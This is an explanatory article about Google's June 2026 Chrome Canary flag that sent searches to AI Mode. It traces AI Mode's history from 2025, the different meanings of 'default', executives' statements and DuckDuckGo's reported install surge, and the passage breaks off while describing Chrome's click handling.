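# Google's June 2026 Chrome experiment that sent searches to AI Mode

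## How a Chrome search works, and what AI Mode and flags are

On 5 June 2026 the technology site Windows Report described a hidden setting in Chrome Canary, the most experimental public build of Google's browser, in *Chrome tests redirecting searches to AI Mode instead of Google Search results*. The setting opened searches in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, instead of on the usual results page. It was off unless a user switched it on. The same day Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for search, called the setting an error and wrote that Google was "not planning to make AI Mode the default for Chrome searches", as Engadget reported in *Google experiments with sending Chrome searches straight to AI* (2026).

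### From the address bar to the results page

Chrome's address bar, which Google calls the omnibox, is at the top of the window and takes both web addresses and searches. The New Tab search box, which Google's engineers call the realbox, is in the middle of the page that Chrome opens in a new tab and does much the same job. When someone types "best hotels in London" into the address bar and presses Enter, Chrome recognizes that the text is not a web address and sends it to the user's search engine, which for most people is Google.

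The search returns the results page, Google's ordinary page of links. According to Engadget, the page opens with an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, followed by blue links to individual websites. Ads and panels such as maps can also appear. AI Overviews don't always appear. Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, says that Google shows one only when its systems judge that a summary would add something to classic search, and that AI Overviews "often don't trigger". The person looking for a hotel may therefore see a generated summary, ads or links first, and cannot choose in advance. Users also cannot switch AI Overviews off. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the closest option is the Web filter, which users can select after searching to show only text links.

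### The same query in AI Mode

Sending the question to AI Mode takes an extra step. According to Google's *Use AI Mode in Chrome*, the user can select the AI Mode button at the right of the address bar or press Tab and then Enter. The New Tab search box has the same button and shortcut. A user who has already searched can choose the AI Mode tab on the results page, or open an AI Overview in full and type a follow-up question beneath it. With the June setting on, the user only had to press Enter.

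AI Mode then splits the question up, which Google calls query fan-out. Google defines this in its current guide for site owners as a set of related, simultaneous queries that the model generates to fetch more results. In Google's example, a question about rescuing a weedy lawn might produce separate searches for good herbicides, chemical-free ways of weeding and advice on keeping weeds from coming back. The London query might split into searches on neighbourhoods, prices and recent reviews, though this is a guess. Nick Fox, a Google senior vice president, has said that a single request can produce tens, hundreds or even thousands of sub-queries, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing trade news site.

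Google's ranking systems fetch pages for these sub-queries from the Search index, the company's catalogue of the web, and the model writes one answer from their contents. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google Search, similarly said on a podcast covered by Search Engine Journal that the system retrieves results for each sub-query and then combines them. But PPC Land cites experiments, published by the agency DEJAN in May 2025, which suggested that AI Mode draws on FastSearch, a quicker retrieval layer with lower-quality results that surfaced in US antitrust filings. Google has not confirmed this.

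AI Mode first shows the user a written answer, with links to supporting pages. In a box labelled "Ask anything" near the bottom of the screen, the user can ask a follow-up question, such as "which of those are near a Tube station?", without starting again. According to Google's help page for AI Mode, the system may show a set of web links instead if it has too little confidence in the quality of a generated response.

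AI Mode and AI Overviews may both use query fan-out, but Google notes that they may also use different models and techniques, so their answers and links vary. That casts doubt on the prediction in Android Central's *Google Chrome tests another massive change to Search* that AI Mode's response would be no different from an AI Overview. The article's point about links is better supported. The results page gives a long list of relevant sites, whereas AI Mode links to the sources of its information. A booking site that ranks eighth for "best hotels in London" still appears on the results page, but it may not appear in AI Mode unless the answer draws on it.

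The other difference is predictability, which Google gives as part of the reason AI Mode exists. In *A closer look inside AI Mode*, an article for Google's blog, Marini (2025) quotes Claudia Smith, a research director at the company, on users who liked AI Overviews but did not know when they would appear. Some deliberately tried to trigger more of them. AI Mode gave those people a place where a generated answer was the normal result.

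### How a change to Chrome reaches its users

Google builds Chrome on Chromium, an open-source project whose code anyone can read. Engineers record each change as a commit with a public note on what it does, which is how Windows Report could quote the engineer behind the June setting.

Engineers may put a feature behind a flag if it is unfinished or Google has not decided whether to release it. Google describes flags as a way to activate browser features that are not available by default. To turn one on, the user opens chrome://flags, finds the flag, sets it to Enabled and relaunches the browser. Picture-in-picture video began behind a flag. Any user could try it and send feedback, the developers improved it, and it is now on for everyone in Chrome.

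A flag can also disappear. Google's *Learn about Chrome flags* warns that flags are temporary, may change or break without notice, and can't be used to change Chrome permanently. Every flag has at least one listed owner and normally a version of Chrome at which it expires. In *Chromium Flag Ownership*, ellyjones and avi advise developers to set the expiry at least one version after they expect the feature to have launched. Their *Chromium Flag Expiry* adds that developers are free to change or remove a flag sooner.

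The new code moves through four release channels, which are versions of Chrome at different stages of testing. Canary is updated daily after minimal testing, and some of its features never reach the other channels. Dev is updated once or twice a week. Beta is close to finished, and Stable is the version nearly everyone means by "Chrome".

In June 2026, Chrome had a four-week release cycle. According to Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle*, developers worked on each numbered version for four weeks, then created a branch and spent four more weeks stabilising it in Beta. A small percentage of Stable users received the version early, and the full release generally reached everybody within one to two weeks. On that schedule, a commit from early June would have reached Stable four to eight weeks later. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) announced on 8 September that Chrome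 was moving to a two-week cycle with version 153. The change did not affect Dev and Canary, according to Google's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*.

Code behind a flag can be in everyone's copy of Stable without changing anything, because turning it on is a separate decision. Google often turns features on through Chrome Variations, which it also calls field trials and, internally, Finch. Google's *Understand Chrome Variations* says that each copy of Chrome requests a configuration file from a Google server at start-up and every 30 minutes. The browser uses the file and a random value stored on the device to assign itself to a group. Chrome's engineers then compare a group that has a feature on with one that has it off, using measures such as page loading times or how often people use the feature. *Manage the Chrome variations framework*, Google's guide for company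 administrators, says that Google then extends the change to progressively larger groups, or withdraws it without waiting for a new version of the browser.

Most features that Variations can control also have a flag, so people easily mix up flags and trials. A user knowingly turns on a flag on one computer, while Google turns on a trial for a random share of users, some of whom may never notice. The June setting was a flag that the user had to enable, and none of the reports by Windows Report, Engadget and Android Central describes Google switching it on for anyone. Android Central did write of a test that had "gotten underway", which could easily have made readers picture a trial.

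A trial can also measure how ordinary users respond to a change, which a flag cannot. People who install Canary and search a hidden list of experiments are a poor guide to everyone else, and there is no comparison group. Google gives the example of a new photo picker in Chrome. Users who received it shared significantly more images at first than they had before, but Google had withheld the feature from a small group, and comparing the two groups over six months showed that the gain shrank considerably. To learn how the public would react to a new kind of search page, Google would need a similar trial, probably a long one.

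### Three things that "default" can mean

Reports about AI in Google Search use the word "default" for at least three different things. The June setting changed only the default destination, which is the page a user reaches by typing a search and pressing Enter without choosing anything. At present, that is the results page. Patel's denial and Android Authority's headline, *Google denies plans to make AI Mode Chrome's default for search*, were both about the default destination. Strictly, the question of whether Google means to make AI answers the normal result of a search is also about this kind of default.

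The default model is the language model that writes the answers in AI Mode when the user has not picked another from the menu. Changing it can alter every answer in AI Mode without sending more searches there. Google changes the default often. PPC Land records several changes, the last on 19 May 2026, when Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default. By August, observers disagreed about whether it still was. Practitioners who tested the menu, including the search consultant Glenn Gabe, reported that most users were getting the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Google's documentation did not name a default. In November the model's name disappeared from the top of the AI Mode screen, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*. Schwartz also reported that Google had given Pro subscribers access to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which only Ultra subscribers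 had before.

People also say AI answers appear "by default" when they mean the AI Overview that Google adds to the results page without being asked. The search still goes to the usual results page, but the page looks different. For a long time an AI Overview showed only its opening lines until the user clicked "Show more". In late August 2026 Google began opening some of them in full. Schwartz (2026), in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, described the effect as an "AI Mode type of experience" that pushed the ordinary results down. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, noticed that the expanded summaries came with an "Ask anything" box that led into AI Mode, apparently only on desktop computers. By 11 November Google was expanding the summary for all searches for definitions, according to *Google Search Expanding AI Overview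 Definitions By Default* (Schwartz, 2026).

Changes like these can gradually make the results page more like AI Mode. If Google showed the full summary for "best hotels in London", a search from the address bar would still open the results page, and Patel's statement would still be literally true. But the user would first see a long generated answer with a box for the next question, which is most of what the June setting showed. The list of links would be further down the page.

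## March 2025 to April 2026: AI Mode goes from an opt-in trial to a button in Chrome

Google opened AI Mode to the public on 5 March 2025 as an experiment in Labs, its programme for trying out unfinished search features. It began by inviting subscribers to Google One AI Premium, a paid plan. Subscribers had to join the experiment and then choose AI Mode over an ordinary search. Google called this a "limited, opt-in experience" in *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*.

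Google said it was responding to "power users" who wanted AI responses for more of their searches. More than a billion people were already using AI Overviews. AI Mode ran on a custom version of Gemini 2.0, the company's language model at the time. Google warned that AI Mode would make mistakes. For example, it might seem to take on a persona or express an opinion when it was supposed to present information from the web objectively.

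### "The future of Google Search"

On 20 May 2025, at its annual developer conference, I/O, Google dropped the sign-up requirement for AI Mode in the US. An AI Mode tab was due to appear over the following weeks in Search and in the search bar of the Google phone app. Users who didn't choose the tab got the same results page as before. People still had to join Labs to get the newest features, such as Deep Search, which writes a long report with citations in a few minutes.

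Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, told the conference that "this is the future of Google Search", according to *AI Mode takes center stage at I/O 2025* (2025). TechRepublic's *New Google Search AI Mode is 'Total Reimagining,' Says CEO Sundar Pichai* also quotes her as saying that Google would "graduate" many of AI Mode's features into the core search experience over time. Google's *AI in Search*, published the same day, makes the same promise and calls AI Mode "a glimpse of what's to come". Reid's first remark sounds like a promise that AI Mode would one day replace the results page, but the plan to graduate features suggests that the page would survive and gradually take over parts of AI Mode.

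The news site Search Engine Roundtable asked Hema Budaraju, a Google vice president of product management, what Reid had meant. Budaraju replied that the way people searched was changing and Google Search would change with it, so AI Mode and AI Overviews were both the future. The site wrote that readers who expected the AI Mode tab to become the default one day "may be right".

Reid went further in an interview with The Verge, quoted in Platformer's *At Google I/O, everything is changing and normal and scary and chill*. "I think the search results page was a construct," she said. Platformer took her to mean that Google had built a page of links because the web consisted of pages, and that good AI models could now get around that structure. She offered a view of why the results page exists, but no plan or date for removing it.

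In Albergotti (2025), *Google's head of search on the company's AI transition*, Semafor's technology editor asked Reid about users who just want their blue links. She said people who wanted the cutting edge, and did not mind the product changing "every other day", should use AI Mode. Everyone else could stay with ordinary Search, get an AI Overview when a question suited one, and go on to AI Mode if they wanted to ask more. She said Google had designed it this way because the whole world would probably not be ready for the same thing at the same time. Google would refine what worked for early adopters and then bring it to everyone else.

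### Pichai's separate tab

In June 2025, Lex Fridman asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, whether AI Mode might one day completely replace the "10 blue links" and the AI Overview. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he answered that the "current plan" was to keep AI Mode as a separate tab for people who really wanted it, and that it was "not yet at the level" of the main search pages. He described the two as "a continuum", in which AI Mode would offer the "bleeding edge" version and features that worked would keep moving to the main page. He also said that sending people to the human-made web would remain "a core design principle", and agreed when Fridman suggested that users would decide how far the change went.

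Pichai left open the possibility of changing the default destination later. He called the plan "current," and his "not yet" suggests that AI Mode might reach the required level in time. But he also described how Google could make AI answers normal without changing the default, by moving enough of AI Mode's features to the results page.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Pichai* (2025) complained that Google's executives had not explained this at I/O, where the site's question got "a weird response". Its headline, that Google would incorporate AI Mode into the main search, slightly overstates what Pichai said. He was talking about moving features one by one and keeping the tab.

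### More countries and more buttons

Over the summer Google made AI Mode available to more people and put it in more places. It began testing a button in its homepage search bar on 11 June, only for Labs users, and opened AI Mode to US Workspace accounts, which people use at work, on 2 July, according to a PPC Land (2025) timeline. India had it before the UK, where the rollout began on 28 July. AI Mode was again a tab on the results page and an option in the Google app, according to the announcement for British users (Budaraju, 2025, *Google Search*). By then Google counted more than 100 million monthly users in the US and India, TechSpot (2025) reported.

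The first of these buttons in Chrome appeared in late July. Li (2025), in *Chrome New Tab Page adding AI Mode shortcut*, found it at the right of the New Tab search box in version 138 of the browser, on Macs and Chromebooks in the US. Clicking it opened an AI Mode page where users typed their question, so they no longer had to go through the results page. Li, who edits the technology site 9to5Google, was already using AI Mode mainly from its own page and rarely switched to it after an ordinary search.

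On 21 August Google extended AI Mode, in English, to more than 180 additional countries and territories. Robby Stein, the vice president of product for Google Search, announced the expansion in *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* (Stein, 2025). AI Mode was still unavailable in the European Union. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he found this out on 7 September, when he tried to open AI Mode while visiting France (Willison, 2025).

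Willison had been trying google.com/ai. On Friday 5 September, Google made this address open AI Mode directly, replacing the longer google.com/aimode. Li (2025), *Google․com/ai now opens Search AI Mode*, adds it to the existing entry points, which were the New Tab button, a button in the phone apps, the filter on the results page and, for some queries, a shortcut in Chrome's address bar. Li went straight to AI Mode for anything that felt like a "prompt type of question" and never switched modes afterwards. Users therefore had to decide what kind of question they had before choosing where to ask it.

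### "Soon", and a correction two days later

Stein posted about the new address on X that Friday, and Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, did the same about an hour later. A user called Burkov thought a shortcut was not enough. AI Mode "must be the default", he wrote, according to PPC Land, because "one more click means infinity". He called it "Google's Kodak moment", after the film company that digital photography ruined. Kilpatrick replied "soon : )" to the wish that AI Mode be the default.

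PPC Land treated the reply as an announcement. It called the reply the clearest sign yet that Google intended to make the change, and suggested this could happen within 12 to 18 months. It also reported that Kilpatrick's post had 369,900 views. The AI news site The Decoder (2025) wrote that AI Mode was "set to become the new default". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode To Become Default For Google Search Soon (Maybe Not...)* (2025) was more cautious. It questioned what "default" would mean, doubted that AI Mode in its existing form would qualify, and expected "a blend" of AI Mode and ordinary search.

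On Sunday 7 September Stein replied that he "wouldn't read too much into this" and that Google was working on making AI Mode easy to reach "for those who want it". According to Search Engine Roundtable, Kilpatrick endorsed the correction on Monday afternoon and later added his own clarification. The Decoder updated its article to say that Kilpatrick agreed with Stein, and Search Engine Land added an update beginning "Maybe not" to its article *Google AI Mode may become the default Google Search experience "soon"*.

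Kilpatrick led product development for Google AI Studio, a tool that developers use to build software with Google's models, while Stein was responsible for the product that would have had to change. Some of the coverage made Kilpatrick's job sound much bigger. Search Engine Roundtable put Kilpatrick in charge of "all AI products at Google", and Search Engine Land wrote "lead product manager for Google". Kilpatrick also hosted a Google podcast and had interviewed Stein on it about the new AI features in Search (Google, *Listen to a conversation about the newest AI capabilities in Search*). Kilpatrick may well have picked up some of the search team's thinking, but had no evident authority to announce its decisions.

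Stein's answer is therefore much better evidence of Google's plans than one word and a smiley. But he described only what his team was doing at the time. He did not say that AI Mode would never be the default, or that nobody was considering it. His phrase "for those who want it" is close to Pichai's description of a tab for people who "really want to experience that".

Burkov exaggerated in the remark about clicks but identified what was at stake. Google had spent six months making AI Mode quicker to reach, but every route still required the user to do something, and only a change of default would remove that step.

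### A button in the address bar

On 18 September 2025, eleven days after Stein's correction, Google announced that AI Mode was coming to Chrome's address bar. In *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features*, Torres (2025), Chrome's vice president of product, listed it sixth among ten additions in what he called the biggest upgrade in the browser's history. He wrote that users would "have the option" of opening AI Mode from the address bar on a computer. The rollout was to start later that month in the US, in English.

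According to Android Authority, the user typed a question and then clicked a small AI Mode button in the address bar. This was quicker than using July's New Tab button, which opened an AI Mode page before the user typed anything. Pressing Enter still led to the results page. Users could remove the button by right-clicking the address bar and unselecting "Always show AI Mode", according to Google's help page.

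The same release let people ask about the web page they were on. Chrome could suggest questions in the address bar, such as "what's the warranty policy?" for someone shopping for a mattress. The answer appeared as an AI Overview beside the page, and follow-up questions went to AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Coming To Chrome Address Bar* (2025) quotes Stein's posts about both features. A question from the address bar could now bring up a generated answer without the user picking AI Mode, but only if it was about the open page. An ordinary search could not easily have answered such questions.

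On 5 November, Google also added an AI Mode button to Chrome for iPhone and Android, initially in the US. It appeared under the search bar on the New Tab page, and users had to tap it to open AI Mode. Google promised in *AI Mode in Chrome is easier to use on iOS and Android* to bring the shortcut to 160 more countries and several more languages, on computers as well as phones.

### From the results page into AI Mode

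Until the end of 2025, most of Google's changes had added ways to choose AI Mode. On 27 January 2026, the company changed the main results page by making Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews worldwide. AI Mode had received versions of the same model shortly before, so the change followed the path Pichai had described, from AI Mode to the main page.

The other change that day took users in the opposite direction, from AI Overviews into AI Mode. Google's *Just ask anything* said people could now ask a follow-up question from an overview and "jump into" a conversation that kept the overview's context. Google said its tests had shown that people preferred this, and described the result as "one fluid experience". 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026) reported that tapping "Show more" to finish reading an overview also led to AI Mode's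 chat interface. Google had been testing this since December.

A person who taps "Show more" has chosen to read the rest of a summary, which is not the same as choosing AI Mode. In a study cited by PPC Land that followed 70 people through eight search tasks, 88% clicked "Show more" on AI Overviews, although the typical reader got only about 30% of the way down the text. The study was small and predated the new design, so it cannot establish how many people ended up in AI Mode, but it suggests that many of them would have arrived there out of an existing habit.

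### AI Mode beside the web page

From 16 April 2026, clicking a link in AI Mode in Chrome on a computer no longer replaced the answer. Chrome opened the website on the right and kept AI Mode on the left, so that the user could go on asking questions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's AI Mode Now Opens Links In Split View On Desktop* (2026) observed that "AI Mode never leaves the scene". Google's *A new way to explore the web with AI Mode in Chrome* gives the example of someone who finds a coffee maker, opens the shop's page and asks how easy the machine is to clean. AI Mode answers using that page and other sources on the web. According to Google, early testers liked not having to switch tabs.

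Google also added a "plus" menu to the New Tab search box. With it, users could attach open tabs, images or files to a question for AI Mode. A student could add lecture slides and class notes and ask for more examples of a difficult idea in statistics. Both features began in the US, and both required the user to open the menu or already be in AI Mode.

Seven months after Kilpatrick said "soon", AI Mode was still not the default in Chrome or on Google's homepage. Search Engine Roundtable's guess of "a blend" had proved more accurate than the headlines about a switch. Google had added an AI Mode button to both of Chrome's search boxes on computers and linked AI Overviews to AI Mode, but had not changed where searches went by default. In Google's coffee maker example, the shopper still has to "head to AI Mode" before describing what to look for.

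## May 2026: the new search box and what Google said about the default

Google rebuilt the search box on its own pages a month after it began opening links beside AI Mode. Liz Reid announced the new box at I/O on 19 May 2026 and called it the biggest upgrade in more than 25 years. Search Engine Roundtable had seen versions of it in tests over the previous year. The rollout began on the day of the announcement in every country and language that had AI Mode, but not everyone had the box that day, according to Near Media's *Google's AI Box, Siri & Spark, Gemini Trust, Zero Traffic*.

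According to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, the box expands to fit a long question and accepts images, files, videos and Chrome tabs as well as text. It also offers suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete" by helping the user word a whole question rather than just finish a phrase. Someone who would once have typed "best hotels in London" might instead ask for a quiet hotel near a Tube station with a cot in the room, and attach a photo of a place they liked. AI Mode already accepted some of these inputs, but VentureBeat pointed out that reaching them had taken extra steps.

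The box had three shortcuts under it, according to 9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent' Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026). One opened AI Mode, one started a spoken conversation and one made images. AI Mode therefore still opened only if the user chose it.

Google also made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode worldwide. Google said the model beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on nearly all benchmarks and produced text four times as fast as comparable models.

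The link from AI Overviews to AI Mode mattered more for ordinary searches. Google had introduced it in January and by May had made it available everywhere on phones and computers. Search Engine Roundtable described the May release as a fuller rollout of a feature "that upset a lot of us". VentureBeat called the change a merger of the two features, though overviews still appeared on the results page and conversations still took place in AI Mode.

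Google promised more features for the summer. Search would build interactive visuals for individual questions, for free. Reid's example was a question about how black holes affect space-time, which would produce an interactive picture inside an AI Overview. Paying subscribers would get "information agents", programs that monitor the web in the background and report back, for instance when a flat that meets the user's requirements comes on the market. In the US, Google would also phone some kinds of local business on a user's behalf. From 19 May, people in nearly 200 countries could connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode without a subscription, so it could use their messages and pictures.

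### Where an ordinary search landed

Reid had answered this at a press briefing the day before the conference. She said the new box was an upgrade of the traditional one, so "the results take you directly to main search rather than AI mode", VentureBeat reported. Some power users went looking for AI Mode, but she said most people did not want to think about whether they needed a traditional page or an "AI-forward" one. She said they could use the familiar box and let Google decide.

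Searches therefore still went to the results page by default. Someone who typed the long question about London hotels and pressed Enter would get that page, quite possibly with an AI Overview above the links. If they asked a second question from the overview, they would move into AI Mode. Google announced no change to where Chrome's address bar sent searches.

In her remark, Reid did not distinguish typed searches from searches with a file or tab attached. Since April, Chrome users had been able to attach files or tabs to questions for AI Mode in the New Tab search box, and Google did not say in its announcement whether the new box treated attachments differently.

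Some coverage gave a different impression. Schneid (2026), in *Google Shifts to AI Search*, wrote for TIME that "instead of the classic list of blue links" Google would "also" generate a page with an AI summary, leading into a conversation with AI Mode. "Instead" suggests that the links had gone, but "also" suggests that they had stayed, which Reid's account supports. Schneid also cited TechCrunch's headline, "Google Search as you know it is over", which would describe a change of default better than it describes the change Google made.

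Lance Ulanoff raised the possibility that the box might choose an AI response for some queries by itself in TechRadar's *This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI* (2026). He wrote that the box was intelligent enough to "decide on the fly" what kind of AI might help, and concluded that AI Mode was now inside the classic search box. He had not seen the AI Mode icon in Google's demonstration video.

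In an emailed reply to Ulanoff, Google described the AI in the box more modestly, as quick access to AI tools and a suggestion system for long questions, "where an AI response is likely the most helpful". Google did not say in that reply or in the announcement that the box would automatically send a plain typed query to AI Mode. Its systems did add an AI Overview to the results page for some queries, but only after the user pressed Enter.

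The new search box could still cause more searches to bring up an AI Overview. This will probably happen if its suggestions lead people to type longer questions and if Google thinks AI answers long questions best.

### "A range of results" and "AI search through and through"

Ulanoff had asked Google whether people who did not want any AI could opt out. They could not opt out of the new box, but Google told him that using it "does not mean that you will only get AI responses", and a spokesperson promised "a range of results" whatever the user asked. The announcement contains almost the same promise.

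On stage, however, Reid said that AI features were no longer just something in search, because "Google search is AI search through and through", according to PPC Land (2026). The search consultant Marie Haynes thought this would not "make a lot of people happy", but that Search had been heading that way for some time.

The two statements don't contradict each other, because a page can have AI in every part of it and still list websites. But the assurance is weaker than it sounds, since "a range of results" doesn't specify how many links there will be or how far down the page they will start. Ulanoff expected the classic results to sit below the AI Overviews, and could imagine a future in which nobody bothered to scroll to them.

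Reid told NPR that people did not want just AI or just the web. "They want a mix of both," she said in the NPR report, carried by Michigan Public as *Ask AI or just Google it?* (2026). Google had learned this from AI Overviews. If she is right, Google has a reason to keep the results page and continue adjusting its mix of AI and web results.

### Pichai on going "full AI mode"

In *I/O 2026*, the published version of his conference speech, Sundar Pichai (2026) said of AI Mode, "People love it," and described search as feeling less like individual queries and more like an ongoing conversation. AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users.

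The hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, asked him whether Google would ever "just go full AI mode". One of them said that many people expected the classic page of ten blue links to disappear at some point and leave AI Mode as the default.

Pichai said he tried "not to get ahead of that", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Is OK With AI Mode Replacing Classic Search*. He wanted to bring users along and make sure the product met their expectations. He said Google's long-term measurements showed people responding well to the changes, but that people also wanted search to be fast and used it to connect with what was on the web. He said Google would stay "methodical" and described the whole thing as "a continuum". He then began a sentence with "But I don't see", broke off, and said, "Sources and links will always be there as part of it."

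Pichai didn't finish the sentence. He may have been about to say that he did not see the classic page going away, but we can't tell from the quotation. The headline goes well beyond what he said. It seems to come from a later exchange about a host who had not done a traditional Google search for a year, in which Pichai said he was comfortable that subscriptions and ads would pay for search. One line of the article has him confirming that links "won't always" be part of Search, which is the opposite of what he says in the quotation beneath it.

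Pichai had also spoken of "a continuum" to Lex Fridman in June 2025, when he mentioned a "current plan" for a separate tab. That plan does not appear in his Hard Fork answer as Search Engine Journal quotes it. He instead gave conditions, and Google was already working on at least one of them, speed. A generated answer takes longer to appear than a list of links, but the company had just given AI Mode a much faster model. Pichai had told the I/O audience that 27 years of working on Search had taught Google that latency, the delay before a response, matters.

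On 26 May Pichai spoke to Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief of The Verge, for the podcast Decoder. Patel asked whether Google's AI search box, its app-building tools and its agents should become one product. "It will," Pichai replied, according to Search Engine Land's *Sundar Pichai*. PPC Land (2026) reports that he compared this to notebooks, which began in NotebookLM, a separate Google product, and then spread through the Gemini app. He said users should not have to think about where a task runs. Reid had been less definite, judging by a headline that Search Engine Land links to: Search and Gemini "may converge, or diverge further".

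A single product could still give more than one kind of result. The same box might return links for a bank's name and use an agent to plan a holiday. But if Google does combine everything, there might be no separate AI Mode to switch to, and it may no longer make much sense to ask whether AI Mode is the default.

Patel also showed Pichai the results for "best Chromebook" on his phone. An AI Overview confidently recommended one. The ads below it were followed by a Reddit thread with a different answer and a news site with a third. Pichai said the result was "probably more opinionated than it should be", and suggested that Google might have personalised it for Patel. The example is a good argument for keeping the links, because Patel could see from the other answers on the page that the overview's choice was disputable. AI Mode might have cited the same sources, but he would have had to open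 them to find out that they disagreed.

Pichai made few firm commitments in the two interviews. He said that sources and links would stay, and that Google's products would reflect high-quality content that people like, which he told Patel was as much as he could promise publishers. He also said that search and agents would become one product, but gave no date. Google could keep all of these commitments even if every search opened in AI Mode, which also has links. Pichai did not promise to keep the results page as the default destination, say that Google had decided to replace it, or say how prominent the links would be. When Patel asked whether publishers were right to plan for no search traffic, as the head of Condé Nast had told his teams to do, Pichai said he was in no position to tell them how to run their business. Reid's remark about "main search" is the clearest statement from that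 month about the default destination, but it describes only the box that Google was releasing.

### The reaction, and DuckDuckGo's six days

Many people in search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of getting websites to rank well on Google, had predicted that AI Mode would become the new results page, according to Near Media. It said Google was not doing that but was integrating AI much more closely into search. Search Engine Land wrote that many people were relieved. Haynes noted that AI Mode had not become the default, "but boy are we getting close to that". She had followed an AI Overview into AI Mode and found that she did not have to click on any of the websites.

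In a post quoted by DesignRush (2026), Lily Ray, an SEO specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, suspected that Google was slowly training people to type longer, more conversational prompts so that it could eventually push them towards "a default AI Mode". Reid had told NPR that people were already asking longer questions in more natural language, which would mean the new box follows an existing habit. Ray and Reid could both be right, because a box that makes room for long questions will also encourage them. But Ray's claim about Google's motive is a guess, and Google has not confirmed it.

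Other critics worried more about control than about the default. Carolina Milanesi, an independent technology analyst, told NPR that she currently gets many answers to a question and feels in control of which one she chooses. She expected to have less control in future, and to be less sure whether a shop had paid for the AI to suggest it. Sarah T. Roberts of UCLA said that Google's rankings had always been inscrutable to users and that AI would make them even harder to understand.

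The most widely reported evidence of a backlash came from DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that markets itself on privacy. The company gave its figures to Tom's Guide (*Google is force-feeding AI with no way to opt*, 2026) and others. They cover 20 to 25 May, the six days after Google's announcement, and show growth compared with the week before.

| DuckDuckGo measure | Average growth | Highest daily growth |
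|---|---|---|
| US app installs | 18.1% | 30.5% (25 May) |
| US installs on Apple's iOS | 33% | nearly 70% (25 May) |
| Visits to its AI-free search page | 22.7% | 27.7% (24 May) |

Gabriel Weinberg, DuckDuckGo's chief executive, said people were coming to DuckDuckGo because Google was "force-feeding AI with no way to opt out". He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but some evidence supports it. Growth lasted six days in a row, so one unusual day can't explain it. CyberInsider (2026) reported that it also continued through the Memorial Day weekend, when activity usually falls. And the AI-free page has little appeal except to people who want to avoid AI.

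The company's other argument is weaker. It said that US growth, at several times the international rate, pointed to Google's "US-centric announcement" as the cause. But Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs* (2026) noted that the new box was rolling out wherever AI Mode was available. Americans may have heard more about the conference than people elsewhere, or something else may have drawn them to the app that week.

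DuckDuckGo also published only percentages, so the figures don't show how many people were involved. An 18.1% rise means 181 extra installs a day if the usual number is 1,000, and 18,100 if it is 100,000. The average also depends on the dates chosen, and including one more day raised it to 20.8% and the peak to 37.6%, according to Shopifreaks' *DuckDuckGo installs surge nearly 21% week-over-week in the U.S* (2026).

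Installing DuckDuckGo doesn't necessarily mean leaving Google, since people can try it briefly and go back, or keep both. Some of the visits to the AI-free page may also have come from people who already used DuckDuckGo. Early gains can fade too, as Google found with Chrome's photo picker. To find out whether Google had lost users, someone would need to know how many newcomers were still searching with DuckDuckGo months later and whether they were searching less with Google.

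DuckDuckGo did not interpret the surge as a rejection of AI. "People just want a choice," said Kamyl Bazbaz, its communications chief. He said two of its most popular search features in years were a filter that removes AI-made images and Search Assist, which writes AI answers at the top of the page. The company has AI summaries and a chatbot, which users can turn off.

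## 5 June 2026: the flag, the reports and Google's denial

Windows Report found a flag in Chrome Canary that sent ordinary typed searches to AI Mode, less than three weeks after Liz Reid said that Google's new search box would lead to "main search". The flag was called "Fulfill Searchbox Queries in AI Mode". Google described it as "Redirects all normal searchbox queries in the omnibox and realbox to AI mode threads" and listed Mac, Windows, Linux and ChromeOS after the description. A thread is a single AI Mode conversation.

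The flag changed both the address bar and the New Tab search box, but only after a user had enabled it and restarted the browser. Schoon reported in 9to5Google's *Google Chrome tests sending users straight to AI Mode instead of Search* that the flag was in the latest Canary build for computers but not on phones. Android Central thought the four operating systems listed beside the flag pointed to "extensive testing", but Chrome's list shows only where a user can turn the flag on.

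Windows Report wrote that the flag covered both of the main places people search the web from, which is true of Chrome on a computer. The description doesn't mention the search box on Google's homepage, the Google phone app or other browsers, so searches there would presumably have gone to the results page as before. Google didn't explain what it meant by "normal" queries. It may have been excluding questions with a file or tab attached, which already went to AI Mode from the New Tab search box.

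### What happened to a search

With the flag on, typing "best hotels in London" and pressing Enter opened a new AI Mode conversation. Web addresses still worked normally, but Schoon found that anything else went to AI Mode, and called the change "a bit jarring" after years of seeing the results page.

"Anything else" included navigational searches, which people make to reach a site they already know. Android Authority's *Google could make AI Mode the default way to search in Chrome* (2026) describes a search for "Android Authority" that went straight to AI Mode. Someone who types the name of their bank usually wants a link to its site rather than an AI conversation about it. At I/O, Reid had said Google would decide whether a question needed a traditional page or an "AI-forward" one. The flag treated every query alike, which is a reason to doubt that Google meant to release it in that form.

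Windows Report nevertheless said the feature looked "complete enough to ship", mainly because of how it handled clicks. When Chrome opens a page, a value called WindowOpenDisposition in Chromium's code specifies where the page goes: the current tab, a new tab, the background or a new window. Users control this by how they click. For example, holding Ctrl while clicking a suggestion under the address bar opens the results in another tab and keeps the current page open.

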